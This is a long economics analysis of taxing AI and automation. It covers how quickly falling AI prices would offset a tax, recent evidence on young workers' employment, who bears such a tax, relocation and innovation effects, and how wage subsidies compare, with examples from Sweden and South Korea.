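A tax delays adoption until falling prices offset it. If a machine gets cheaper slowly, even a low tax delays its adoption by months. AI gets cheaper much faster, so a one-year delay takes a 100 percent tax if the price halves in that year and a 400 percent tax if it falls to a fifth.

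A short delay in automating every task would save few jobs. If AI took over work equal to 1 million jobs a year, a ten-day delay would mean that at any given time people were still doing work equal to about 27,000 jobs that AI would otherwise have taken over.

### How fast AI gets cheaper

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) measured the cost of reaching a given score on three tests covering advanced science, competition mathematics and software engineering. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a test by the lowest price any provider charged for them. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of a given score fell roughly five- to tenfold a year among the models that offered the best value. The software estimate is the least certain because it rests on only 21 prices. The last two columns of the table are therefore the most realistic.

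The rates behind this average vary widely. On the science test, the cost of achieving scores in the lowest band fell only 1.7-fold a year, while the cost for the highest band fell 31-fold. A 2 percent tax would delay adoption by two weeks at the slower rate and two days at the faster one. Even a 50 percent tax would delay it by nine months at most.

An earlier analysis by Epoch AI, a research group, found that prices fell much faster, from 9-fold to 900-fold a year depending on the test and the score. Gundlach and colleagues think their figures are lower partly because they count all the tokens a model needs. Newer models often reason at length before they answer, so the price per token can fall faster than the price of an answer.

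Their data end a year ago, but price competition has continued. In August 2026, PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all cut or frozen their token prices within six weeks. A price cut of about 9 percent would offset a 10 percent tax.

### When the formula fails

Price often isn't what holds firms back. The US Census Bureau has asked hundreds of thousands of businesses whether they use AI to produce goods or services. The share that said yes rose from about 5 percent in early 2024 to about 10 percent in late 2025, according to Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*. Over roughly the same period, the estimates by Gundlach and colleagues imply that the price of a given level of performance fell 13- to 38-fold. If the fall in price had caused all of the increase in use, a 2 percent tax would have reduced the number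 of firms using AI by about one in 200. The true effect on that number was probably smaller, since AI also got better. (The survey doesn't show how much each firm used AI, which a tax could also change.)

A hospital waiting for evidence that an AI system makes few mistakes will adopt it when that evidence arrives. If the system is much cheaper than staff by then, a small tax will not delay adoption. A small tax would not have delayed the retailer in the earlier example either, which paid $1 per conversation for AI customer service instead of $4.50 for staff. The tax would have to exceed 350 percent to make staff cheaper.

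The cost of reorganising work means that AI must get cheaper before a firm adopts it, but if the tax doesn't apply to that cost, the extra wait is still ln(1 + *t*)/*g*. The wait gets longer if the tax also covers costs that don't fall. Suppose the retailer's vendor had to charge $3 per conversation for setup and human supervision, plus the price of the tokens. Without a tax, the retailer would adopt the service when the tokens cost $1.50, for a total of $4.50. With a 3 percent tax on the whole fee, the tokens would have to fall to $1.37, which would take another three weeks if token prices fall fivefold a year. A 3 percent tax on the tokens alone would cause a delay of one week. With a 50 percent tax on the whole fee, the retailer would never adopt the service, because setup and supervision alone would cost $4.50.

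A charge fixed in dollars doesn't shrink as AI gets cheaper. The payroll-equivalent charge in the retailer's example was $6,120 a year for each agent's work, or nearly 14 percent of the agent's cost. If AI prices fell fivefold a year, that charge would delay adoption by about a month. If the charge were as large as the agent's full cost, AI would never be cheaper than the agent.

The formula is also of little use for firms that always want the newest model. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the most advanced models rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models got bigger and reasoned for longer. A law firm that needs a better model than its opponent's may therefore pay more every year. A tax might lead it to use an older model for routine work, but probably wouldn't make it go back to using junior lawyers.

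For most other firms, the high prices of the most capable models should not last. An essay from Epoch AI argues that the cost per use of a new ability can be significant at first but then falls quickly. A worker whose task only the newest model can do may keep their job while that model costs more than they do. At the rates now under discussion, a tax would extend this period by only days or weeks, because prices have fallen fastest for the most capable models.

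### Fewer hires rather than more layoffs

By late 2026, the clearest sign of displacement in the US was that young people were struggling to get office jobs. *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a November report from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, two groups that study work and training, put white-collar employment about 1.5 million jobs below its 2005–2019 trend (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the gap to reduced hiring, not layoffs.

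AI can't explain all of the decline. The report itself mentions higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. The decline also began when few firms used AI (3.7 percent of businesses in the Census survey in September 2023). The figure of 1.5 million depends on the assumption that white-collar jobs would have kept growing as they did before 2020.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) has more detailed evidence, from the payroll company ADP's monthly records on between 3.5 and 5 million US employees. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by 11 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by 10 percent in the others. Their employment in the most exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others. A year earlier the gap was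 15 percent. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no comparable gap among experienced workers and no widespread job losses.

The gap among young workers comes from hiring rather than layoffs. Hiring fell more in highly exposed occupations than elsewhere. Young people have become less likely to leave their jobs since 2022, and that drop was no smaller in the exposed occupations.

The best reason to think AI caused the job losses is that they are concentrated in occupations where people use it to do tasks for them. In occupations where people mostly use AI to help with their own work, employment was flat or rising. But when Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations shrinks, in one sample from 18 to 9 percentage points. When they also account for interest rates and remote work, it is 8 points and no longer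 statistically significant. This could mean that something else hurt graduate jobs, or that AI did, since it mainly affects work that graduates do. The gap is also larger in the ADP data than in national surveys, and employment in exposed occupations was already following a somewhat different trend before ChatGPT. Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have measured the effect of AI.

Other studies find that AI has had little or no effect on jobs. In the Census survey, 95.7 percent of businesses said in the winter of 2025–26 that AI had not changed their total employment over the past six months. The rest split almost evenly between increases and decreases. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no jump in graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, even when they counted people who wanted a job but weren't looking for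 one. An October analysis by the Yale Budget Lab also found no clear link between AI and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear*. Humlum and Vestergaard's *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* linked Danish surveys of AI use to official records and ruled out effects on earnings or hours larger than 2 percent. Its results cover only the first two years after ChatGPT's release, before AI agents could do long pieces of work alone.

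These findings conflict less than they seem to. A graduate who can't find an office job and works in a café isn't unemployed, so the loss wouldn't show up in unemployment figures. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that graduates in the subjects most exposed to AI had initial employment 5 percentage points lower and initial earnings 13 percent lower, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. Managers may also not count a job as lost to AI if their company never advertised it.

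Layoffs could still come later. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, reports that Goldman Sachs expects another year in which firms hire and fire few people.

If hiring is the main problem, the case for a temporary tax looks weaker. In the model by Guerreiro and colleagues, the tax helps older workers who can't change occupation, while young people choose safer careers. In the payroll data, older workers in exposed occupations have kept their jobs, and young people can't get hired. But firms make new hiring decisions every year, so a high enough tax could affect those decisions without having to reverse any layoffs.

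### A tax rate that follows wages

In Choi and Connell's model, an AI tax designed on the assumption that AI will replace workers causes large losses if AI instead makes them more valuable, and a policy designed on the opposite assumption does badly if AI replaces them. This concern applies mainly to high taxes, since a 2 percent tax that delays a useful tool by four days can't do much harm through the delay.

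They propose a Pigouvian tax on automation that applies when real wages (wages after inflation) fall and becomes a subsidy when they rise. Of the policies they compared, only this one improved welfare in both scenarios. It might also attract support from people who disagree about AI, because each side expects the rate to move in the direction it favours.

Choi and Connell would first remove the difference between taxes on labour and capital, which a government could do without knowing how AI affects workers. They would then add a national sales tax on AI use. An independent body would set the rate, which could be negative, according to the change in real wages or the unemployment that AI causes.

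Such a body would have had trouble setting a rate in 2026. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment had changed but base pay had not. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, found weaker real wage growth in occupations that use AI heavily, especially among low earners, but no effect on employment. A body that followed wages would have had good reason to tax AI based on the Apollo paper, but none based on the results from Brynjolfsson and colleagues.

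Average wages can rise because firms stop hiring young people. Suppose a firm employs 10 juniors at $40,000 and 90 experienced people at $80,000, so average pay is $76,000. If two juniors leave and the firm doesn't replace them, the average rises by 1 percent although nobody got a raise. A simple wage rule would then subsidise the AI that replaced the juniors. To avoid this, the body would have to track the same people's pay over time, but those records leave out anyone who never got a first job.

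The body would also need to know why wages moved. If an energy shock raises prices by 5 percent and pay rises by 3 percent, real wages fall by about 2 percent, and firms would pay a tax on AI even though AI didn't cause the fall. If many people retire and the shortage of workers pushes wages up, the government would subsidise AI even if AI was replacing people. The body could compare occupations that use AI with others that don't, but this would miss effects on everyone, such as lower prices.

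Unemployment caused by AI is no easier to measure. The *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)*, by Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026), uses unemployment insurance claims, which are available quickly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite related work by Hyman that found signs of more layoffs among exposed graduates in California, so job losses may not come only from slower hiring. But someone who has never had a job usually can't claim unemployment insurance, so this measure would miss many of the young people firms aren't hiring. H.R. 10044 links its rates to unemployment of any kind, so they don't depend on whether AI was the cause.

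Data on new work may arrive even later. Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn't keeping up with jobs* argues that jobs created by new technology are hard to capture in standard statistics. If the body setting the tax saw old jobs disappear before it could count the new ones, it would set the tax too high.

Better data are coming, because the Stanford group behind the payroll study now plans to update its main results every month (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*). But even six months is a long time to wait for a clear trend, given how fast AI is changing. If prices fall fivefold a year, AI costs 55 percent less after six months, and only a tax of about 124 percent would restore the original cost.

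Perhaps the hardest problem is that AI may help some workers and replace others at the same time. In the payroll data, employment grew among experienced workers in occupations where people use AI to support their own work, but fell among the youngest workers in occupations where AI does the tasks itself. A single national rate can't subsidise the first use while taxing the second. If experienced workers' pay rose enough to lift the average, the rule would make AI cheaper even for firms that had stopped hiring the youngest workers.

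## Who bears the tax, and whether production and innovation move

The estimates of how long a tax would delay AI assumed that AI companies add the whole tax to their prices and that AI keeps getting cheaper at the same pace. Both assumptions could be wrong. AI companies may absorb part of the tax, firms may move work or computing to another country, and developers may change what they invent.

### How buyers and suppliers share the burden

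Even if the law requires AI companies to pay the tax, most of the burden falls on whichever group can least easily change its behaviour. That group could be the suppliers of AI, the firms that adopt it, those firms' customers or their workers.

When many suppliers compete, a simple formula gives the pass-through rate, which is the share of a small tax that reaches buyers as a higher price:

pass-through rate = *ε*<sub>S</sub> / (*ε*<sub>S</sub> + *ε*<sub>D</sub>)

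Here *ε*<sub>S</sub> is the elasticity of supply, or how strongly suppliers expand when the price rises, and *ε*<sub>D</sub> is the elasticity of demand, or how strongly buyers cut back. The retailer's AI customer service costs $1 per conversation. A 10-cent tax would raise that price by 9 cents if *ε*<sub>D</sub> is 1 and suppliers can easily rent more computers (*ε*<sub>S</sub> = 9). If AI chips are scarce and *ε*<sub>S</sub> is only 0.5, the price would rise by about 3 cents and suppliers would absorb the other 7. A new tax could therefore fall mainly on suppliers at first and on buyers later, as suppliers adjust how much capacity they build.

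The formula doesn't apply to a supplier that dominates its market and sets its own price. The next table compares competing suppliers with a dominant one, in a country whose firms buy 750 million conversations a year at $1 each and would buy 10 million fewer for each cent the price rose. Each conversation costs the competing suppliers $1 to provide and the dominant supplier 25 cents. The dominant supplier still charges $1 because that price maximizes its profit.

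| Effect of a 10-cent tax | Competing suppliers | Dominant supplier |
|---|---|---|
| New price | $1.10 | $1.05 |
| Conversations sold | 650 million | 700 million |
| Loss to buyers | $70 million | $36 million |
| Loss to suppliers | $0 | $73 million |
| Tax revenue | $65 million | $70 million |
| Losses minus revenue | $5 million | $39 million |

The competing suppliers can't absorb any of the tax, because they were only covering their costs. The dominant supplier has a large profit margin and gives up part of it to keep customers. The tax wastes more in this second case, though it may look fairer, because each conversation that buyers give up was worth at least $1 to them and cost the supplier only 25 cents to provide.

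A dominant supplier doesn't always absorb part of the tax. If demand had the same elasticity at every price, the supplier in the table would raise its price to $1.40, an increase of four times the tax. With the demand in the table, replacing the fixed charge with a tax of 10 percent of the price would raise the price by only 1.4 cents, because the government would also take a tenth of any price increase. The tax would bring in about $75 million. So the percentage taxes in most token tax proposals have an advantage over a fixed charge if one company dominates.

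A tax on the dominant supplier's profits would do better still. The supplier in the table earns $562.5 million before the tax, so a profit tax of about 12.4 percent would raise the same $70 million and leave the price at $1. That is why Korinek and Lockwood favour taxing such profits. But a profit tax wouldn't slow automation, since buyers would pay the same price.

For ordinary tasks, the AI market in 2026 looks closer to the competitive case. The leading companies have been cutting prices, several make no profit, and firms can switch to models they can download for free. But a company that is first to offer a new ability may dominate for a few months. Nobody has measured how much of a token tax companies would pass on to buyers. Irwin, Wu and Barez argue for token taxes in *Position* (2026) but leave that question to future research. They worry that higher prices could push out users who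 can barely afford AI now.

### From the adopting firm to its workers

A firm that pays more for AI can raise its prices, accept a lower profit or pay its staff less. Its choice depends partly on its competitors. If every retailer uses AI customer service, they all face the same tax, and shoppers will probably pay most of it. A retailer that automated before its competitors can't rely on them to raise their prices too, so its owners will bear more of the tax.

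The best evidence on how much of the tax workers would bear comes from studies of corporate taxes. Clemens Fuest, Andreas Peichl and Sebastian Siegloch (2018), in *Do Higher Corporate Taxes Reduce Wages?*, studied 6,800 changes in German municipalities' local business tax rates. Workers bore about half the burden through lower wages, and low-skilled, young and female workers bore more than others. Juan Carlos Suárez Serrato and Owen Zidar (2016), in *Who Benefits from State Corporate Tax Cuts?*, estimated that workers in US states bear 30 to 35 percent, firm owners about 40 percent and landowners the rest.

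These shares don't carry over directly to an automation tax. Like a corporate tax, an automation tax reduces the profit a firm can share with its staff. But it also makes machines more expensive relative to people, so workers who compete with the machines may gain while their colleagues lose. Both studies also cover local taxes, which firms can escape by moving a short distance. A national tax is harder to escape, so owners may bear more of it. Neither study covers the part of the tax that a supplier absorbs.

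The amounts may be small. A 10 percent tax on the retailer's AI service would come to $40,000 a year. If the supplier absorbs half and shoppers pay half of the remainder, the retailer is left with $10,000 of the tax. If its workers bear half of that, and their whole share falls on the 60 agents who kept their jobs, each loses about $83 a year. The tax itself would not help the 40 agents who lost their jobs, because AI would still be far cheaper than employing them.

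In the model in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, the effect of a tax on robots and computing on inequality depends on how the revenue is spent. The tax reduces inequality if it pays for a basic income and increases it if it subsidises AI, while using it for a labour subsidy falls between the two. A consumption tax follows the same pattern.

### Three ways to leave

Opponents often warn that an automation tax will drive business abroad. ITIF argues that slower adoption can shift investment and production to countries where firms can raise productivity faster, and points out that China installed more industrial robots in 2023 than the rest of the world combined. Its article offers no evidence from an actual tax. The warning also lumps together firms that move a factory or office, AI companies that move their computing, and firms that stay where they are but buy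 from abroad.

| Tax in one country | Reason to move factories or offices? | Reason to move computing? | What firms could buy from abroad untaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| On robots installed there | Yes | No | Goods that robots make elsewhere |
| On data centre electricity there | Little | Yes | AI services that run elsewhere |
| On AI services from domestic suppliers | Yes | Yes, if the supplier moves too | Foreign AI services |
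| On all AI services that firms use there, including imports | Yes | No | Goods and services that others make with AI |

Moving a factory is slow and expensive, so a low robot tax is unlikely to justify it alone. The tax matters more when a company is choosing where to build its next factory. Office work moves more easily. The retailer's own agents cost $4.50 per conversation. If a call centre in a poorer country charged $1.50, an AI tax above 50 percent would make the call centre cheaper than AI, and the work would move there. No AI tax would bring the work back to the retailer's own agents, because the call centre would still be cheaper than they are, so the tax would only protect jobs in another country.

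Computing can move without the customer noticing. Faivre and Cen warn that taxes on electricity or water may lead AI companies to look for the lowest taxes, including in other countries. The incentive to move is weak at the rates under discussion. A data centre running at 100 megawatts all year would pay about $8.8 million under a tax of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour. If the centre cost $3 billion to build and equip, the annual tax would be about 0.3 percent of that investment.

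An existing data centre is also hard to abandon. Ohio's regulator makes large ones pay for at least 85 percent of the electricity capacity they reserve, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. A company planning a new data centre has not yet made that commitment, and it may find sites in two neighbouring states almost equally good. State taxes should therefore affect the choice of site more than national taxes do. There is no direct evidence of this yet, because taxes aimed at AI computing are too new.

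### Robots in Spain and the United States

Research on robots and trade gives some idea of who would get the work if one country taxed robots. In *Robots and Reshoring* (2020), Marius Faber compared local labour markets in Mexico from 1990 to 2015. Places whose industries were more exposed to robots in the United States lost jobs relative to other places, and their exports fell. Job losses were largest among machine operators with little education. American firms seem to have used robots for work that Mexican workers would otherwise have done.

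By that reasoning, a US robot tax would return some of this work to Mexico rather than to American workers. Mexico would benefit, and other countries in the same position might too. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, fear that AI and related automation could reverse what developing countries have gained from joining the world economy. But the tax would do less to help a US politician keep a promise to protect jobs at home.

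By contrast, Katherine Stapleton and Michael Webb's *Automation, Trade and Multinational Activity* (2020) found that Spanish manufacturers that adopted robots between 1990 and 2016 imported more from lower-income countries and opened more subsidiaries there. Robots made these firms more productive, so they grew and needed more supplies. The effect came from firms that had not already moved production abroad. Firms that had didn't import significantly more, and lower-income countries supplied a smaller share of their imports.

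A robot tax in Spain might then have reduced work at home and abroad by keeping such firms smaller. The two findings are compatible. Stapleton and Webb followed firms that adopted robots, and their growth may have come partly at the expense of competitors. Faber measured whole regions, which include the losses as well as the gains. Mexico also does much of the assembly work that robots can take over for US industry.

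Together, the two studies suggest that a tax in one country saves fewer jobs there when foreign workers are the next cheapest alternative to a robot, though neither study examines a tax or AI. The evidence on Korea's smaller tax credit covers investment and jobs within the country, so it doesn't show how much production would move abroad.

### Taxing AI where firms use it

A country can prevent some of these moves by taxing AI where it is used instead of where it runs. If a 10 percent tax forces the retailer's domestic supplier to charge $1.10 while an untaxed foreign supplier charges $1.03, the retailer switches to the foreign supplier. The government then collects nothing, and no agent gets a job back. If imports are taxed at the same 10 percent, the foreign service costs about $1.13 and the retailer has no reason to switch.

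The same rule would exempt AI that domestic companies sell to customers abroad. An AI company would owe the same tax on its sales in a country wherever it put its computers or headquarters. Irwin and colleagues point out that a tax on the company's profits, by contrast, gives it a reason to run its models in a low-tax country.

When a business buys a service from a foreign company, value-added tax rules in many cases already require it to report the purchase and calculate the tax itself. The business usually deducts the same amount straight away. An automation tax could use those reports but disallow the deduction. It would also have to cover business customers, whom Irwin and colleagues propose to exempt.

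Some gaps would remain, because the invoice shows who bought the AI, and the buyer may not be in the country where the AI is used. The retailer's foreign subsidiary could buy the service and use it to answer questions from shoppers at home. The retailer could also hire a foreign call centre that uses AI. It would then be importing customer service instead of AI, and the government would have to estimate how much AI went into that service. Such an estimate would be close to impossible for imported goods such as cars or shirts.

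Taxing use also affects which country bears the burden. If the dominant supplier in the earlier table is foreign, the tax costs local firms $36 million but brings their government $70 million, so the importing country gains $34 million at the supplier's expense. If suppliers compete, the importing country loses $5 million. A country that imports AI from a few powerful companies can therefore gain by taxing it, which gives those companies' home country a reason to retaliate.

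Digital services taxes are a precedent. Several European countries introduced them. The taxes fell mostly on American companies, and the United States threatened tariffs in response. Irwin and colleagues suggest that countries act as a group, and cite the EU's privacy and AI laws as evidence that a large market can withstand US opposition. A small country acting alone would be in a weaker position.

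### Less research or different research

Opponents fear that an automation tax would reduce research, while some supporters hope it would redirect research toward helping workers. Both could happen, and either could matter more than the tax's direct effect on price. If AI prices fall fivefold a year and AI would otherwise become cheap enough to take over a task in three years, a 2 percent tax would delay that by about four days. If the tax also made prices fall 4 percent more slowly, the delay would be more than six weeks.

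A tax on automation may discourage research by reducing what an inventor can earn from a new machine. Irwin and colleagues concede that higher personal and corporate taxes reduce patenting and lead innovative firms to move. One study they cite, by Ufuk Akcigit, Salomé Baslandze and Stefanie Stantcheva, is about inventors moving to countries with lower income taxes. An inventor can avoid an income tax by moving, but not a tax on AI that customers use in France. A tax on use therefore gives inventors little reason to leave, though it still makes their work less profitable.

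The closest evidence on automation research concerns wages. In *Induced Automation Innovation*, Hémous, Olsen and colleagues (2024) studied patents for machinery such as robots and machine tools. They classified a type of machinery as automation if its patents often used words such as "robot" or "numerical control". They then followed 3,236 firms from 1997 to 2011 and estimated where each firm's customers were from the countries in which it had filed earlier patents.

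When low-skilled workers became 1 percent more expensive for a firm's customers, the firm filed 2 to 5 percent more automation patents about two years later. Its patents for other machinery didn't change significantly. A general boom should have raised both kinds, so it is a less likely explanation for the result.

No study has measured how patents respond to an automation tax. If inventors respond to more expensive machines as they do to cheaper labour, a worldwide tax of 5 percent would reduce automation patents by about 9 to 22 percent. A tax in one country would do much less. The United States accounts for about 21 percent of the average firm's market in the study these estimates are based on, so a 5 percent US tax would reduce that firm's automation patents by 2 to 5 percent. Other countries would still get most of the same machines.

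Small effects on research can grow, though, because inventors build on one another's work. A change in the incentive to adopt a machine has no further effect once every firm has bought it, but a change in research alters what later inventors start from. In a simulation by Hémous and colleagues, a permanent 10 percent fall in the pay of skilled workers relative to unskilled ones raised automation's share of machinery patents by 4.3 percentage points on average. More than half of the increase came from firms learning from each other's inventions.

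The same study also examined Germany's Hartz reforms of 2003 to 2005, which held down the cost of low-skilled labour. Foreign firms with about a tenth of their market in Germany increased their automation patents by 27 percent less between 2005 and 2010 than firms with no exposure to Germany. The theory predicts an effect in this direction, but this one looks too large. Hémous and colleagues compare it with the 31 percent fall that their wage estimates imply, but that figure appears to be for a firm that sells only in Germany. For a firm with a tenth of its market there, the estimates imply a fall of about 3 percent. The gap between the two groups of firms also began to close after 2010, so the effect may have been temporary, or the financial crisis may have affected the results.

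This evidence only partly supports what advocates of redirected research hope for. Cheaper labour led firms to file fewer automation patents, but they did not clearly file more for other machinery. An automation tax might therefore lower the share of research that goes into replacing workers without adding research that helps them.

AI research could also respond to wages differently from research on machinery. In the patent data, higher pay for skilled workers reduced automation research, probably because skilled people work with the machines. AI can replace skilled office workers, so higher pay for them may encourage AI research. The researchers want more work on this question, according to *Rising Wages Drive Innovation in Automation Technology*, a University of Zurich press release on the study.

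A tax can also redirect research without protecting jobs. Faivre and Cen point out that an AI company could respond to a tax on electricity by designing models that give shorter answers. A fixed charge per token would encourage the same thing. Shorter answers may save energy, but a model that gives them still replaces the customer service worker.

### Steering technology toward work that helps people

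Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz ask what a government should do if it can influence which technologies firms develop but can't redistribute money directly. In their model, firms left alone choose whatever technology produces the most. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Steering Technological Progress*, derive a tax that depends on who gains and who loses:

tax on a technology = − average of (change in a person's income × how much more than average an extra dollar matters to that person)

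If the result is negative, the government should subsidise the technology. In an economy with equal numbers of engineers and packers, an invention that raised each engineer's income by $300 and lowered each packer's by $100 would raise output by $100 per person. If an extra dollar matters three times as much to a packer as to an engineer, society is no better off with the invention than without it, and the formula gives a tax of $100 per person, which cancels the whole gain.

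Korinek and Stiglitz apply the idea to automation. In their model, machines and people share a set of tasks, and the amounts of machinery and labour are fixed. If machines make up 40 percent of the economy's resources, firms automate 40 of every 100 tasks, which produces the most output. By the paper's equations, stopping at 35 tasks would reduce output by only 0.5 percent, while raising workers' income by about 8 percent and lowering machine owners' income by 13 percent. A government that gives more weight to workers should therefore choose less automation.

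The gain looks large partly because the amount of machinery can't fall in the model. In reality, owners who earn 13 percent less would invest less, and workers would eventually have less equipment. A government that can make transfers has less need to steer technology. *Steering Technological Progress* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2026), a later version of the paper, finds that as technology makes labour less valuable, the value of steering first rises and then falls.

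Firms may also choose the wrong kind of technology, even by a standard that ignores inequality. Workers with specialised skills can bargain for higher pay, so in the 2021 version firms choose technology that makes workers easier to replace, even if it produces less.

### Whether a government can tell which inventions help

The main objection is that a government can't know in advance which inventions help workers. The abstract of the 2021 paper cites intelligent assistants, which make workers more productive, as an example of technology that helps them. But the paper's own model implies that such tools can lower pay, because firms need fewer hours of work if each worker gets more done and customers don't want much more of the product.

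Korinek and Stiglitz think this happened to taxi drivers. Ride-hailing software lets drivers spend less time looking for passengers, so the same number of drivers can provide more rides, and the return to driving seems to have fallen. By contrast, software that diagnoses diseases automates part of a doctor's job but could raise the value of the advice doctors give afterwards.

To set the right tax on an invention, a government would have to know, before anyone has used it, how strongly demand responds to price and how the tasks in a job fit together. Korinek and Stiglitz acknowledge the practical difficulties and say that the effect of many new inventions on production is unclear. They suggest that innovators may be best placed to predict the effects of their own work, and that unions could influence what employers buy. But an innovator who expects to pay a tax on machines that replace workers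 has an incentive to predict that a machine will help workers. Governments also pay for a lot of AI research, and could consider its likely effect on jobs when they choose what to fund. Funding mistakes would probably do less damage than tax mistakes, because companies could still develop whatever the government declined to support.

Korinek and Stiglitz also recommend lower taxes on labour, or even subsidies for it, which avoid this problem. The patent evidence supports this approach more directly than it supports an automation tax, because Hémous and colleagues measured how inventors respond to the cost of labour.

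## How wage subsidies and transfers compare

Instead of taxing machines, a government can encourage firms to keep workers by paying part of their wages. A wage subsidy is a payment or tax cut, to the employer or the worker, that depends on someone being employed. In the warehouse example, a 10 percent tax raised the robot's yearly cost from $22,000 to $24,200, so the packer, at $23,000, kept the job. A subsidy of 9.1 percent of wages would also save the job, because it would lower the packer's cost to $20,909 while the untaxed robot still cost $22,000. Under either policy, a robot still moves the pallets, because the subsidy only cuts the cost of moving them by hand from $27,500 to $25,000, which is more than the robot costs.

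A wage subsidy at rate *s* changes the relative price of workers and machines as much as a machine tax at rate *t* when

*s* = *t* / (1 + *t*)

But the tax raises the firm's total costs, while the subsidy lowers them.

| Policy | Who packs? | Who moves pallets? | Warehouse's yearly cost | Effect on the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Robot | Robot | $44,000 | $0 |
| 10% tax on robots | Worker | Robot | $47,200 | +$2,200 |
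| 9.1% wage subsidy | Worker | Robot | $42,909 | −$2,091 |
| 9.1% wage subsidy and a 10% tax on all costs | Worker | Robot | $47,200 | +$2,200 |

The last row matches the robot tax exactly. A tax on machines is the same as a wage subsidy combined with a tax on everything the firm spends, which works like a sales tax in a competitive market. So the choice between the robot tax and the subsidy is mostly about whether the warehouse's customers pay to keep the packer, as they do under the tax, or taxpayers do.

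The difference in total costs also affects how much the firm sells. The next table uses the textbook firm from the first section, whose costs are 30 percent machines and 70 percent labour. Its elasticity of substitution is 0.7, and the going wage stays the same.

| | Customers hardly react to price (*ε* = 0.4) | Customers can buy elsewhere (*ε* = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs with a 10% machine tax | +0.9% | −2.4% |
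| Jobs with a 9.1% wage subsidy | +4.5% | +11.5% |
| Machines with a 10% machine tax | −6.1% | −9.4% |
| Machines with a 9.1% wage subsidy | −1.9% | +5.1% |

The subsidy creates more jobs in both columns, but it is a less reliable way to slow automation. If customers can buy elsewhere, the subsidised firm grows enough to buy more machines as well as hire more people. The subsidy also costs about $7 for every $100 the firm used to spend, whereas the tax brings in just under $3.

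The 11.5 percent figure is also too high for a whole country, because some of those customers come from other firms. A national subsidy would raise wages too, unless many people were out of work.

### Paying for jobs that would have existed anyway

A wage subsidy also pays for workers the firm would have employed anyway. Suppose the warehouse has eight drivers and supervisors who cost $30,000 each and whom no machine can replace. A 9.1 percent subsidy on all wages pays the warehouse $21,818 a year for these eight people and $2,091 for the packer. The government spends $23,909 to save one job, which is more than the packer's $23,000 cost.

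Subsidising only the jobs that machines are about to take would cost far less than a general subsidy, but the government would have to know which jobs those are, which is as hard as knowing which machines to tax. Real subsidies instead depend on things a tax office can check, such as a worker's age or income, or whether the firm's headcount has grown.

### Sweden's tax cut for young workers

Between 2007 and 2009, Sweden cut the payroll tax that employers pay on top of wages from about 31.4 percent to 15.5 percent for workers who were 26 or younger at the end of the year. This reduced the cost of employing them by 12.1 percent. *Payroll Taxes, Firm Behavior, and Rent Sharing* (Saez, Schoefer and Seim, 2019) compares employment in this age group with employment among slightly older people, before and after the cut.

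The share of the young labour force in work rose by 2.1 percentage points, an elasticity of 0.21. Employment at ages 28 and over hardly changed, so employers don't seem to have replaced older workers with younger ones.

The estimates imply that about 83 percent of the young labour force had work before the cut, so only about one subsidised job in 40 was extra. Each extra job therefore cost the government almost five times what an employer used to pay for a young worker. For a worker who cost an employer $40,000 a year, that is nearly $200,000 a year, before subtracting the taxes these workers pay and the benefits they no longer claim. Even after subtracting those, the cost would probably be well above the $46,000 per job in Acemoglu and colleagues' simulations of a cut in labour taxes.

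Firms with many young workers also increased their capital after the cut, along with their sales and staff, so the cut did not stop them from buying machines. The effects appear stronger at firms that were probably short of cash, which suggests that the subsidy worked partly by giving firms cash.

Saez and colleagues also found that young workers' pay didn't rise relative to that of slightly older people. Instead, firms with many young workers raised everyone's pay. Compared with firms that had fewer young workers, they saved an extra 2.4 percent of labour costs and raised average pay by 1.9 percent, so their average worker became hardly any cheaper relative to a machine.

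A cut of this size would do little to delay AI adoption. By the formula above, it is equivalent to a machine tax of about 13.8 percent, which would delay adoption by about a month if AI prices fall fivefold a year.

The Swedish cut covered workers of almost the same ages as the young Americans whose employment has fallen in occupations exposed to AI. But about 80 percent of the Swedish employment gain came from people staying in work longer, and the American problem is that firms aren't hiring. A subsidy that mainly prolongs jobs may do little for a graduate who can't get a first job.

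The payroll tax cut, though, compares well with a token tax in terms of administration. The government's payroll software applied the lower rate automatically, so nearly every employer received it. The cut also gives a firm that runs its own AI model no advantage over one that buys AI from a vendor.

### South Korea's credit for added staff

A subsidy that pays only for additional workers should waste less money. South Korea gives firms a tax credit for each full-time employee they add, and changed the amounts from 2026. According to the accounting firm KPMG, a small firm in the metropolitan area that hired a young person used to get 14.5 million won a year for three years. It now gets 7 million won in the first year, 16 million in the second and 17 million in the third, or roughly $30,000 in total. The total is slightly lower, but more of it depends on the employee staying.

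The revision also stops paying larger firms for small increases. A medium-sized firm gets nothing for its first five extra employees, and a large firm gets nothing for its first ten, so a large firm that adds 12 eligible people gets the credit for two. This excludes some of the hiring that would have happened anyway, but a firm growing quickly for other reasons still gets the credit.

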